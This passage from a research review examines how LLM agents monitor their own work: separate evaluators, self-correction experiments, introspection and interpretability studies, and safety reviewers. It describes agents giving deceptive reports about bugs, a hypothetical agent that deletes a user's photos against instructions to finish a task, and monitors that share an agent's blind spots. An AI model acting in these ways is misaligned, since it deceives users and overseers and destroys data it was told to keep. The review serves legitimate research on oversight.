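| Monitor with the agent's blind spots | 20% | 5% | 91.35% | 16% |
| Good monitor, but the agent often repeats its mistakes | 80% | 5% | 93.55% | 26% |

If shared blind spots cut detection to 20%, most of the benefit disappears. The quality of the retry matters too. In the last row, the agent corrects only half the errors the monitor flags, and the share of finished runs is half that with the good monitor.

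Cacioli's Δ also measures the difference D − F, with withdrawn answers in place of flagged steps. If Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its Δ of 39.4 points, checked an agent's steps equally well, and the retries were independent, the agent in this example would finish about 26% of its runs, a useful improvement from self-checking alone. However, the same model's Δ ranged from 8.3 points on Cacioli's learning task to 93.0 on a task that compared magnitudes, so an average is a poor guide to how well a model will check a particular kind of work.

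### Mistakes in a model's own text

Research on self-correction without outside feedback has produced mixed results. Huang and others, in a paper first released in 2023, found that models give themselves worse feedback when they have no access to the right answers. In their 2026 survey of metacognition, Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which prompting a model to reflect improved its reasoning, but also a study in which reflection by reasoning models reinforced errors.

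When self-correction fails, the model may lack the knowledge to recognise the error, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. To tell these apart, Tsui gave models the same error in two places. In the internal condition, the error was at the end of the model's own unfinished response, and the model could continue from there. In the external condition, the error was in the user's message, and the model wrote a new response. One model ended its turn without correcting the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared as the model's own answer, but corrected it when the user made it.

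Tsui measured the difference with a score called the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own text) / (share corrected in the user's text)

The blind spot is the percentage drop in a model's correction rate when an error is in its own text rather than the user's. A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's text but only 28% in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school-level mathematics solutions with inserted errors, and 448 harder solutions containing real LLM mistakes. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

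These figures overstate the benefit of a separate monitor, because most of the errors were not the model's own. Tsui also showed models their own uncorrected errors as if the user had made them, and the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to produce the right answer for the rest, in which case showing them the text again could not help. In the 20-step example, correcting 10.8% of wrong steps without introducing new errors would raise the share of finished runs from 12% to only about 15%.

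Some of the blind spot may also have come from the format, because the model had to respond to the user in the external condition but could stop in the internal one. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of starting a new turn. Adding "Wait" after the error, which gave the model a reason to keep writing, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own text.

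| Model | Ordinary response (%) | With "Wait" (%) | Reasoning version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

Adding the word "Wait" therefore helped nearly as much as switching to a reasoning model, without any separate monitor. But every problem in the three sets contained an error, so this result measures only detection. A model that changed every answer after "Wait", right or wrong, could do well on this test and still be useless in practice. An engineer would also need to know how often the word leads a model to abandon a right answer, which is the equivalent of F in the worked example.

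Tsui found that correction words such as "Wait" and "However" are rare in the fine-tuning data for ordinary models and common in text from reasoning models. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected errors in their own text slightly more often than errors in the user's. Moving an error from their own response to the user's message would therefore help these models little. A monitor would have to offer something more, such as different knowledge or a test result.

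Tsui also shifted the activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, along a direction associated with the speaker's role. This direction is the average activation for errors in the model's text minus the average for the same errors in the user's text. When Tsui shifted the activations away from the model's role and towards the user's, the models generally corrected more of their own errors. A random shift of the same size mostly had little effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it probably works in another way. The results support the idea that a model treats its own text differently, at least in models of this size.

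### Evaluators that are too generous

Many tasks require a judgement of quality and may have no single right answer. In a 2026 engineering post on agents that build software for hours at a time, Anthropic reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it, even when a person would find it mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no automatic test can decide whether the work is good.

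The engineer who wrote the post therefore used one agent to generate the work and another to evaluate it. The design was inspired by generative adversarial networks rather than by the brain. In that machine-learning method, one network produces examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. Separation alone did not make the evaluator strict, because it was also an LLM and tended to rate LLM-written text and code generously. In early runs it found real faults, then judged them unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and revised its prompt over several rounds. Making the evaluator stricter in this way was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

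Besides reading the work, the evaluator used a browser tool to click through the running application and compared what happened with criteria the two agents had agreed on beforehand. One part of a project had 27 such criteria. If the work fell below the threshold on any of the broader measures, such as functionality, the generator had to fix it. Some of the benefit therefore came from outside tests, which a generator could also run on its own work.

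In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 built a program for making simple video games, once as a single agent and once with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game, but it cost over 20 times as much and its evaluator missed some faults. This comparison cannot show how much the evaluator contributed, because the three-agent version also had far more computation and a planner that turned the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features.

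In the design experiments, the engineer gave the grading criteria to both the generator and the evaluator. Even the first version of a page, produced before any feedback, was noticeably better than one made without the criteria. Some of the improvement an engineer would credit to the evaluator may therefore come from telling the generator what counts as good work. Later versions generally scored higher, but the engineer sometimes preferred one from the middle of the run, so the evaluator's scores didn't always match the judgement they were meant to reproduce.

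The evaluator's usefulness also depended on the model. After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer cut the evaluation to a single pass at the end of the build. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense for tasks the model could now do reliably, but it still found important problems in work at the limit of the model's ability. This fits the worked example, in which a monitor has fewer errors to catch as the agent improves.

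Anthropic's observations do not show that LLMs favour their own work over others'. A model could also give its own work high marks because it is lenient towards all work, or towards all LLM output. To measure self-preference, researchers would have a model grade its own work and comparable work from people and other models, without labels, and compare its grades with independent ones. Using a different model as the grader could remove self-preference, but a stricter prompt or a fixed set of tests is a better response to general leniency.

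### Separate instructions and separate conversations

Some designs keep the working and monitoring roles in one conversation and instruct the model to ignore material meant for the other role. Cheng and Song (2026), in *When the Loop Closes*, argue that this cannot fully isolate them. A transformer determines how much each earlier token influences the next one by converting scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

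This weight is greater than zero for any finite scores. An instruction to ignore a passage can reduce the passage's influence, but only removing the passage from the input is certain to eliminate it. The argument is correct, but it does not show that the remaining influence is large enough to matter. A token with a score 10 points below another's gets only about 1/22,000 of the other token's weight.

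The evidence is a single case, in which one of the researchers both designed and used the system. The researcher wrote a long set of prompts for an LLM system meant to help them regulate their own thinking. The system had an analytical mode, an emotional mode and a mode for reflecting on the system itself. A file described the researcher's values and emotional life, and the researcher used the prompts to tell the model to keep this material out of the analytical and reflective modes.

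Within 48 hours of finishing the system, the researcher was letting the LLM make decisions and answering criticism with its text without saying so. Two people noticed the change before they knew about the system, and one later became a co-author. The researcher could describe the problem accurately but carried on. The behaviour ended after another person interrupted the sessions and the researcher took medication and slept. No similar episode occurred with a redesigned system that required a separate conversation for each mode.

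Cheng and Song acknowledge that the behaviour may have been partly or wholly a hypomanic episode, since the researcher has a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder and had finished the first system in an overnight session. The researcher also used the second system after learning what had gone wrong with the first. The case therefore cannot establish that separate conversations made the difference, and it concerns a person's self-monitoring, not an agent's. The useful part for agent design is the point about attention, which does not depend on the case.

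### Detecting errors without acting on them

Separation can also help when a model has monitoring without control. In Cacioli's test, GPT-5.4, like Sonnet 4.6, withdrew many more wrong answers than right ones but almost never asked for a hint. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only top model to do some of both. Its Δ was 31.6 points, and it asked for a hint on 13.9% of items.

DeepSeek R1 had the opposite failure. It withdrew 91–99% of its answers in the five main tasks, although it scored 100% on the four that measured accuracy. A program that discarded every answer R1 withdrew would lose nearly all of its correct ones. Cacioli suggests that R1's long reasoning raised enough doubts to make it cautious about everything. Another reasoning model, Qwen 80B Think, kept nearly all its answers, so long reasoning does not always have this effect.

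*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether control from outside would help. The experiment used 16 models and 597 agent tasks, each with two parts that required different skills. Wang had already measured each model's accuracy in eight domains, and generally called a domain weak if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The main score was the confident failure rate, the share of weak-domain parts that a model attempted on its own and got wrong. The table gives the averages under four conditions.

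| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own accuracy | 60.0% |
| Model receives its scores for each domain | 60.5% |
| Model receives its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program uses the scores to decide who does the task | 14.3% |

Giving models their scores made no difference. This is some of the clearest evidence that information alone is not enough, because the models had scores showing they were weak in a domain and still went ahead without seeking help. Fifteen of the 16 models had answered fewer than half of the earlier questions correctly across all domains, so a below-median score was a good reason to seek help. Wang concludes that only an outside constraint is effective, but the instruction also led to a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.0004).

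The drop to 14.3% is less impressive because the scoring made it almost automatic. The outside program used the list of weak domains to decide which tasks to take away from the model, and the score counted failures only in those same domains. In another of Wang's analyses, the same kind of rule took away 48.4% of the tasks and reduced the rate to zero. Wang's figures for the reduction also vary. The paper describes it as 76%, but elsewhere gives about 562 failures per 1,000 tasks without the constraint and 214 with it, a reduction of 62%.

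The share of tasks solved in the end is a fairer measure than the confident failure rate, and by that measure outside control helped much less than the headline figure suggests. The share depends on who receives the tasks that the program hands over, whereas the confident failure rate in effect counts all of those tasks as solved. With a recipient that was right 50.2% of the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%. Wang estimates a gain of about 25 percentage points with a recipient that is right 80% of the time. The model would not have failed on 38.7% of the tasks that the program handed over.

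Wang's evidence that the models could detect their own weaknesses is also indirect. The "MIRROR gap", one of the main measures, compares a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers with its accuracy when it answers freely. It does not measure confidence directly, and it did not predict confident failures once Wang took accuracy into account. The models also seemed to have little usable self-knowledge on tasks that combined two domains, where every model's average confidence was above 73% but its accuracy was below 54%. Some of the failures may therefore reflect poor monitoring as well as poor control.

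Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, interpret Wang's results as monitoring without control, which Nelson and Narens described. They argue that an agent needs a separate meta level, with a monitor that follows the whole run and a controller that can intervene. They say that loops in which a model reflects and retries usually revise one answer and leave the rest of the run unregulated. They propose tests for a meta level, such as recording whether an agent detects that a task cannot be solved, but report no experiments.

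Wang's outside program is only a partial example of the layer that Upreti and colleagues have in mind. It assigned tasks by domain using scores from an earlier test and did not monitor the agent during the task. If an agent strong in installation got stuck on an easy installation task, the program would let it continue. The result supports taking some decisions away from the model, but an engineer could do that with a simple rule instead of a monitor.

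### Matched computation and coordination

A separate monitor uses computation that the agent could have spent in other ways. In the 20-step example, if a check costs as much as an action, the good monitor raises the cost of each step from 1 call to about 2.1 calls, counting retries. For about the same price, the agent could make two complete attempts at the task. If an outside test can recognise a successful run, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

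1 − (1 − 0.12)² ≈ 0.23

By this measure, the good monitor is well worth the computation it uses, because 52% of runs finish with it. Only 16% finish with the monitor that misses the same errors as the agent, so that computation would be better used on a second attempt. The two options are about equal when the monitor catches 37% of errors. Both calculations assume that mistakes are independent. An agent that always fails at the same step would gain nothing from a second attempt, but a monitor could still stop it before it did damage.

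The comparison also depends on the outside test. Without it, the system would have to choose between the two finished runs, and an LLM evaluator making that choice would also miss some kinds of error. If the test exists, it can replace the monitor at the end of the run, though it may come too late to prevent an irreversible action.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, matched the prompts, tools and computation in a large comparison of single agents and teams of agents. They tested 260 configurations of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game and software engineering. The teams took four forms:

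- In independent teams, agents work separately and the system combines their results.
- In decentralised teams, agents exchange messages directly.
- In centralised teams, a coordinator directs the others and checks their results.
- In hybrid teams, a coordinator directs the others, but they can also exchange messages.

The largest relative improvement over the single agent was 80.8%, by a centralised team in financial analysis, where the work divides easily into separate parts. The largest decline was 70%, in planning, where each step depends on the ones before it. Every kind of team did worse than the single agent at planning, by at least 39%. Decentralised teams were 9.2% better than the single agent at web browsing.

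Central checking did limit the spread of mistakes. By Kim and colleagues' measure, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4. They attribute the difference to the coordinator, which can catch errors before combining the results. This is evidence for a separate checker within a team, but it does not show that a single agent needs one, because some of the errors the coordinator catches arise only when several agents work with incomplete information.

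The drawbacks of a team come partly from this division of information. A single agent keeps its whole history in one place, but team members have to compress what they know into messages, which loses some of it. When the total number of tokens is fixed, each member also has fewer for its own work, which hurt most in tasks that required many tools. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because it is an average over very different tasks and their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. The model was better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

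Other comparisons had similar results. Kim and colleagues cite research by Smit and others in which debate between several LLMs did not reliably beat single-model methods, such as generating several answers and taking the most common one. They also cite a study by Gao and others in which the advantage of teams shrank as the underlying models improved. In Xie's small reinforcement-learning agents, integrated monitoring did not beat a larger network without it.

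None of the four kinds of team is just an agent with a monitor. The coordinator in a centralised team also divides up the work, and the other members act on the task themselves. A monitor that only reads the agent's record and occasionally comments leaves the history in one place, so it should lose less information than a team does. But reading that record can use many tokens on a long task. If each step adds 500 tokens to the record, the agent produces 10,000 in 20 steps, but a monitor that rereads the whole record after every step processes 105,000. Reading only the latest steps would use fewer tokens, but the monitor could miss a command that the agent had tried and abandoned earlier in the run.

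## Whether monitoring has to be built in or can be learned

A separate monitor would waste computation if the model had already learned to monitor itself during training. Some researchers argue that engineers have to build the part of an agent that supervises the rest, because training alone cannot produce it. Others have examined trained models and found signs of monitoring that nobody designed.

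### The case for an engineered executive layer

Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio made the case for built-in monitoring in a 2020 workshop paper, *Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex*. They argued that neural networks lacked the planning and flexible control that the prefrontal cortex provides, and that its structure could guide the design of better networks.

Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about LLM agents in *Beyond Scaling*. They say a decade of training ever larger models has produced something like the back of the brain, with its command of language and facts. An agent also needs an executive layer to break down goals, manage its memory and choose tools. They claim that this layer "must be explicitly engineered" in the software around the model, because more training on text will not produce it.

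Tian and colleagues support the claim by pointing to patients with damage confined to the PFC, who can speak fluently and keep their general knowledge but fail at tasks that take several steps. They argue that today's LLMs show the same pattern, and conclude that a working agent needs a separate executive layer. Their top research priority for this layer is an "artificial ACC", a small module that detects conflict and drift and corrects the agent.

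They also give an engineering reason for the artificial ACC that does not depend on the brain. They want personal agents to run on phones and laptops, using models with about 4 billion parameters. A large model can often recover from a series of failed attempts, but a small one may not, so the surrounding software has to correct it. This is reasonable, but a small model must also be able to use the correction, and the two smallest models in Khan and Khan's tests may not have been able to.

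*Brain-inspired AI Agent* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) assigns ten functions of an agent to areas of the cortex and related structures. It assigns reflection, for example, to the medial PFC and the DMN, and memory to the hippocampus and PFC. Each module could be an LLM or another program, and would switch on when a task needed it. Yu and colleagues present the design as a concept that they aim to build and validate.

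Their scheme leaves most design decisions open. The decision-making, reasoning and optimisation modules all have the dorsolateral PFC as a core area. The ACC is a core area only for emotion, although it also belongs to the network for decision-making. None of the ten modules mainly detects errors, so an engineer who followed the scheme would still have to decide whether to add a monitor.

### From a brain lesion to a design rule

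If damage to one brain area harms planning but spares language, then planning in that brain depends on tissue that isn't necessary for language. Fleming and colleagues' results from patients with frontopolar damage support a similar separation between performance and confidence. But deriving a rule for software from such findings requires further assumptions.

Tian and colleagues have to assume that an LLM with the patients' symptoms lacks the part that the patients lost, but the same symptoms can have other causes. They estimate that an agent's task commonly takes 50 to 100 actions. An agent that gets each action right 98% of the time, and never recovers from an error, would complete only 36% of tasks with 50 actions (0.98^50) and 13% of tasks with 100. It would look incapable of long plans even if no particular component were missing. Raising its accuracy per action to 99.8% would let it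 complete 90% of the 50-action tasks. Adding a monitor might be the easiest way to get there, but we can't infer from the symptoms that it is the only way.

They also have to assume that functions which are separate in the brain need separate parts in software. A lesion in an adult shows where a function ended up but not how it got there. Learning also shapes the prefrontal cortex, and training might likewise set aside some of a network's capacity for control without an engineer specifying which part.

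If the argument is right, a model without a separate executive part will remain poor at planning, but the success of reasoning models on planning puzzles is evidence against this. Tian and colleagues could reply that a puzzle is much simpler than managing someone's files and calendar, and that every LLM agent already runs inside software that stores its history and executes its commands. Developers clearly have to build that part of the executive layer, but it is an open question whether the software must also detect when something has gone wrong.

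### Learning to backtrack

Reasoning models often stop in the middle of a solution, reject a step and try another. In 2025, DeepSeek reported that this behaviour had appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Zero during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers in the right format and gave it no worked examples of checking. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions and began to re-examine its earlier steps. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

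Rewarding a model for right answers can also teach it to check its work. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a problem and checks its work in eight of them. Six of the checked solutions are right, compared with four of the unchecked ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the average score is 0.75 for checked solutions, 0.5 for unchecked ones and 0.625 overall. Training makes the text of above-average solutions more likely, so checking becomes more common even though nobody rewarded it directly.

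The same example shows some limits of the method. A useless check in a correct solution gets the same reward as a useful one. The method also needs answers that a program can mark, which are easy to get in mathematics but hard for many agent tasks. If the model never checked its work, training would have no checks to reinforce.

Gandhi and others tested that last point in 2025 with two small models and a number puzzle. Qwen2.5-3B, which already checked and backtracked at times, improved much more with reinforcement learning than Llama-3.2-3B, which rarely did. After fine-tuning on examples of these behaviours, Llama reached a similar level, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model check its work more often, but the model must already do so occasionally, and it usually learns this from text written by people or other models.

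Learned reflection also has its own faults. Liu and colleagues describe models that repeat the same flawed reasoning or give an answer that contradicts it. A monitor is supposed to catch this kind of repetition, but here it occurs during reflection itself.

### Reports about internal states

A model could learn to backtrack just by reading what it has written. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can also report on their activations. A report passed only if it was accurate, depended on the internal state it described, and came before the model could have inferred that state from its own output.

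For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked about that word and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for the word. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added one of the patterns at a single layer, and asked whether the model detected anything. A trial counted as a success if the model reported the detection before mentioning the word and also named the concept. Another LLM judged the responses.

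Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The injections did not increase Opus 4.1's rate of yes answers to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the successes.

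Used as an alarm, this ability would almost never raise a false alarm but would miss four out of five events. In one miss, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it did not detect a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The injected pattern had influenced the text even though the model's report about itself was wrong.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. The later study *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also uses a prompt that explains the procedure and tells the model to expect an injection on half the trials. An agent at work would get no such warning before something went wrong.

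Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to everyday self-monitoring. He inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations that preceded the answer, the model accepted the word as intended. Its judgement therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. But checking output against intention would not help the agent that keeps repeating its installation command, because the agent intends the command every time.

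None of the base models, which had been trained only to predict text, detected injections more often than they raised false alarms. Later training therefore seems to matter, but Lindsey could not determine whether it creates the ability or makes an existing one easier to use. His experiments also do not establish that the model represents its own state internally. It might instead use a simpler mechanism that happens to detect these injections.

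Ji-An and others (2025) used a method borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people learn to influence a signal from their own brain. They gave LLMs sentences, each labelled with how strongly it activated the model along a chosen direction. The models then had to predict the label for a new sentence, or shift their activations along that direction.

The models did better with more examples, and with directions that had a clear meaning or accounted for more of the variation in their activations. Ji-An and others concluded that the models could monitor only a small part of their internal activity. Predicting a label is also weaker evidence of self-monitoring than Lindsey's injection experiments. A sentence determines the activations, so a model could learn which sentences get which label without access to its own state.

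### A workspace that no one designed

Global workspace theory tries to explain how people become aware of only some information. It holds that many specialised processes run side by side in the brain, and that a few of their results enter a shared workspace that the other processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude models.

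They searched for internal patterns that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ and h_final is the list at the last layer. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ alters the last layer's activations, at the same point in the text or later. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to one context. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output weights gives a direction in the activations for every token in its vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the patterns that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

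Researchers tested the J-space by swapping one concept for another. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" without mentioning spiders. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

To test whether the J-space has a special role, they also built concept representations without using J_ℓ and split each into a part inside the J-space and the remainder. The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the expected effect.

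| What they swapped | Naming an item the model had thought of | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions themselves | 88 | 60 |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder of the concept | 5 | 28 |

A swap counted as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs in the naming task, or if the new answer was the most likely output in the question task. The part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of the variation in the concepts used for naming and about 10–15% in those used for questions, but it produced most of the effect. The remainder's success rate on questions dropped from 28% to 6% when the researchers also stopped it from acting through the J-space.

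Gurnee and colleagues also produced a deficit similar to that of Tian and colleagues' patient in a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each point in the text, they removed the ten most active word directions, except those for words the model was about to output. The model remained fluent, and its scores for classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. When they did this over a wide band of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero. A network without a built-in executive part can therefore lose multi-step reasoning and keep its language, so training had already separated the two to some degree. This weakens the claim that an LLM lacks whatever such patients have lost, though answering a two-step question is far simpler than running an agent for hours.

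A workspace makes information available, which is different from judging whether the agent is doing well. Some checks do not use the workspace. In one test on eight passages, researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model answered questions about a Spanish text. The model named the language as French, but it still detected a French sentence that they had inserted.

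More direct signs of self-monitoring appeared in Sonnet 4.5 and were much weaker or absent in its base model. The researchers told both models to copy a sentence without thinking about a certain concept. The concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" ranked among the top five J-space readings in 93% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 17% with the base model. The figures for "damn" were 82% and 30%. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues call this only a tentative trace of metacognition, because the instruction itself might have prompted these words, whether or not the model failed to follow it.

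In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, but the start of its answer was written for it so that it picked the option it liked less. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, but the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases, another example of monitoring with little control. When the inserted answer was a factual error or clearly wrong for the person it was meant for, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. Control may therefore depend on the kind of conflict, and continuing with a less preferred option is not necessarily a mistake.

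The method behind these results finds only concepts with a one-token name, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readings. The experiments also come from Anthropic, the company that trains the models, though it did invite outside comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that the work was still changing while they corresponded with Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Readings for open models are also publicly available, so other researchers can check the method.

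### When the check comes before the answer

Monitoring that arises in training may end up in the wrong part of the network. In *The Validation Gap* (2025), Bertolazzi and others studied how four smaller LLMs detect mistakes in simple arithmetic. They traced which internal connections mattered by comparing how the models processed correct and incorrect solutions and by intervening on parts of the network. The models relied heavily on "consistency heads", components that check whether the numbers in a solution match on the surface. This check took place in the middle layers, before most of the calculation, which happened in later layers.

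A model with this layout can work out that 7 + 5 is 12 and still accept a written answer of 13, because the check happens before the result is ready. The study used small models and easy sums, so larger models may check differently, but the readings from Gurnee and colleagues show a similar order of calculation in Claude Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 became the top reading about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about 8% later, and 49 only in the final layers.

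Information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones, so a result computed in a late layer cannot reach a check in an earlier layer while the model is producing the same token. But the model can write the result down and process it again from the first layer. This may be partly why written reasoning helps with checking. Gurnee and colleagues also found a result that is consistent with this. Removing the J-space contents harmed performance on school-level mathematics much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

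### Training thought and its regulation separately

Some researchers build in a division between thinking and regulation, then let training determine what each part does. ReMA (2025) trains two LLM agents together by reinforcement learning. A high-level agent writes plans and guidance, and a low-level agent works out the solution. ReMA reports better results on difficult mathematics than training a single agent. In the basic version, however, the high-level agent writes before the low-level agent begins, so it controls the work without monitoring it.

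MERA (2025) divides a single model's reasoning into segments that work on the problem and segments that decide whether to continue, go back or stop. During reinforcement learning, it updates the model only on the control segments, so the reward acts on those decisions instead of on the whole solution. This addresses the weakness in the example with 16 solutions, where useful checks and everything around them earned the same reward. MERA reports higher accuracy and shorter reasoning. However, its developers chose the boundary between the two kinds of segment, and the result does not show that their choice was the best one.

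Gurnee and colleagues tried training regulation without adding a module. They inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" into unfinished agent tasks and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on good answers to it. They then tested the model without the question. The table gives average scores from an LLM grader, where 0 is fully honest and 1 is openly deceptive.

| Test | Original model | After training | Trained model with ethics-related directions removed |
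|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a bug the agent had invented (27 cases) | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role with a hidden instruction to deceive (100 cases) | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Removing directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" reversed most of the gain in the first test and about half in the second. Training on what the model would say about its conduct thus changed its conduct even when nobody asked about it. It is less clear whether the model compares its plans with a principle, since a concept can influence an answer without any comparison.

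Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners (AlKhamissi and others, 2025) splits each layer of a language model into four experts, each matched to a brain network. The experts handle language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and none of them is a monitor. The world expert corresponds to the DMN. Disabling an expert mainly harms the tasks that fit its role, which confirms that the experts specialise. But the developers trained them towards these roles from the start, so the specialisation is not evidence that the brain's divisions are the natural ones for software.

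### Similarity to recordings of the default mode network

A resemblance between a model's activations and recordings from the DMN does not by itself show that the model has learned a DMN of its own. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of 20 open LLMs with DMN activity in fMRI recordings of 162 people, after eight exclusions. The people had thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, and the models were given the same instructions.

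The comparison used representational similarity analysis, which measures how different the brain patterns are for each pair of objects, and how different the model's activations are for the same pair. It then ranks the pairs by each measure and correlates the two rankings. The correlation is high when objects with similar brain patterns also have similar model activations. Each person saw about 23 objects in each task, which gives about 253 pairs.

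Two systems can match in this way without working alike. Suppose, as an invented example, that the difference between DMN patterns is 0.2 for a kite and a balloon, 0.8 for a kite and a brick, and 0.9 for a balloon and a brick. If the kite weighs 100 grams, the balloon 5 and the brick 2,500, their weights differ by 95, 2,400 and 2,495 grams. Both sets of differences rank the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, even though a kitchen scale could produce the weights without having a DMN. An accidental match is less likely with hundreds of pairs, but the method still compares relations between objects, not the systems that produce them.

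Across models, alignment with the DMN rose with model size (r = 0.55) and with the originality of the model's ideas (r = 0.52). Each correlation accounts for about 30% of the variation in alignment. Neither trend appeared without the instructions, in a control task about the objects' physical properties, or in a brain network for sensation and movement. This is fair evidence that the trends are related to creative thinking.

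The study's details make it hard to identify any part of a model with the DMN. Ismayilzada and colleagues used whichever layer matched the brain data best, and its depth depended on whether they took the activations for the last token or averaged over all tokens. Alignment with the DMN correlated more strongly with model size when they used the last token, and more strongly with originality when they averaged. Both correlations weakened once the models had written a response. Alignment with the frontoparietal network, which neuroscientists associate with control, also rose with originality. Versions of the same Llama model that differed only in their later training also differed in alignment, although they shared an architecture.

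To make a stronger case for an artificial DMN, researchers would need to find a part of the model that becomes more active during recollection and imagination than during other tasks, and show that removing it harms those abilities more than others. Even such a part might not monitor the agent.

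## Separate reviewers and steering systems proposed for safety

An agent can complete its task and still do something its user has forbidden. For example, an agent might run out of disk space while installing software, after its user has told it not to delete any files. If it deletes a folder of old photographs to make room, the installation succeeds, and a monitor that tracks only progress detects no problem. Training can make this worse, because rewarding an agent for finishing tasks teaches it to favour whatever finishes them. Some researchers therefore propose a separate component that checks each plan against the agent's instructions before the agent acts, and that isn't rewarded when the task succeeds.

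### A new reviewer for each plan

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who spent about 23 years studying human thought with neural-network models of the brain, proposed a separate reviewer for AI agents in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023). Whenever the agent produces a plan, the program around it starts new instances of an LLM and gives them scripted questions, such as how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Other instances estimate how likely each bad outcome is, and the program averages their estimates. The program can then send the plan back for revision or, if an outcome is both too severe and too likely, consult a person.

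In the disk example, three instances might put the chance that the user still wants the photographs at 30%, 60% and 90%. The average is 60%, well above the 5% limit for a permanent loss, so the program would ask the user. Averaging reduces errors that differ between instances, but not errors they share. If all three instances mistook the folder for leftover installation files, they might each answer 1%, and the plan would pass.

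Herd compares the arrangement to a committee that brings in a new person to review each plan. The newcomer missed the earlier discussion, so only the description of the plan can influence them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI also has a model criticise a response against written principles, but the published method uses the improved response to train the model, whereas Herd's reviewer can stop the plan it is reviewing.

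Herd expects the safety check to require few extra resources, because developers will want a similar review anyway to find out whether a plan will work. However, they could keep the questions about success and drop those about harm. Herd concedes that developers will be under pressure to weaken a reviewer that uses too many resources or rejects too many plans.

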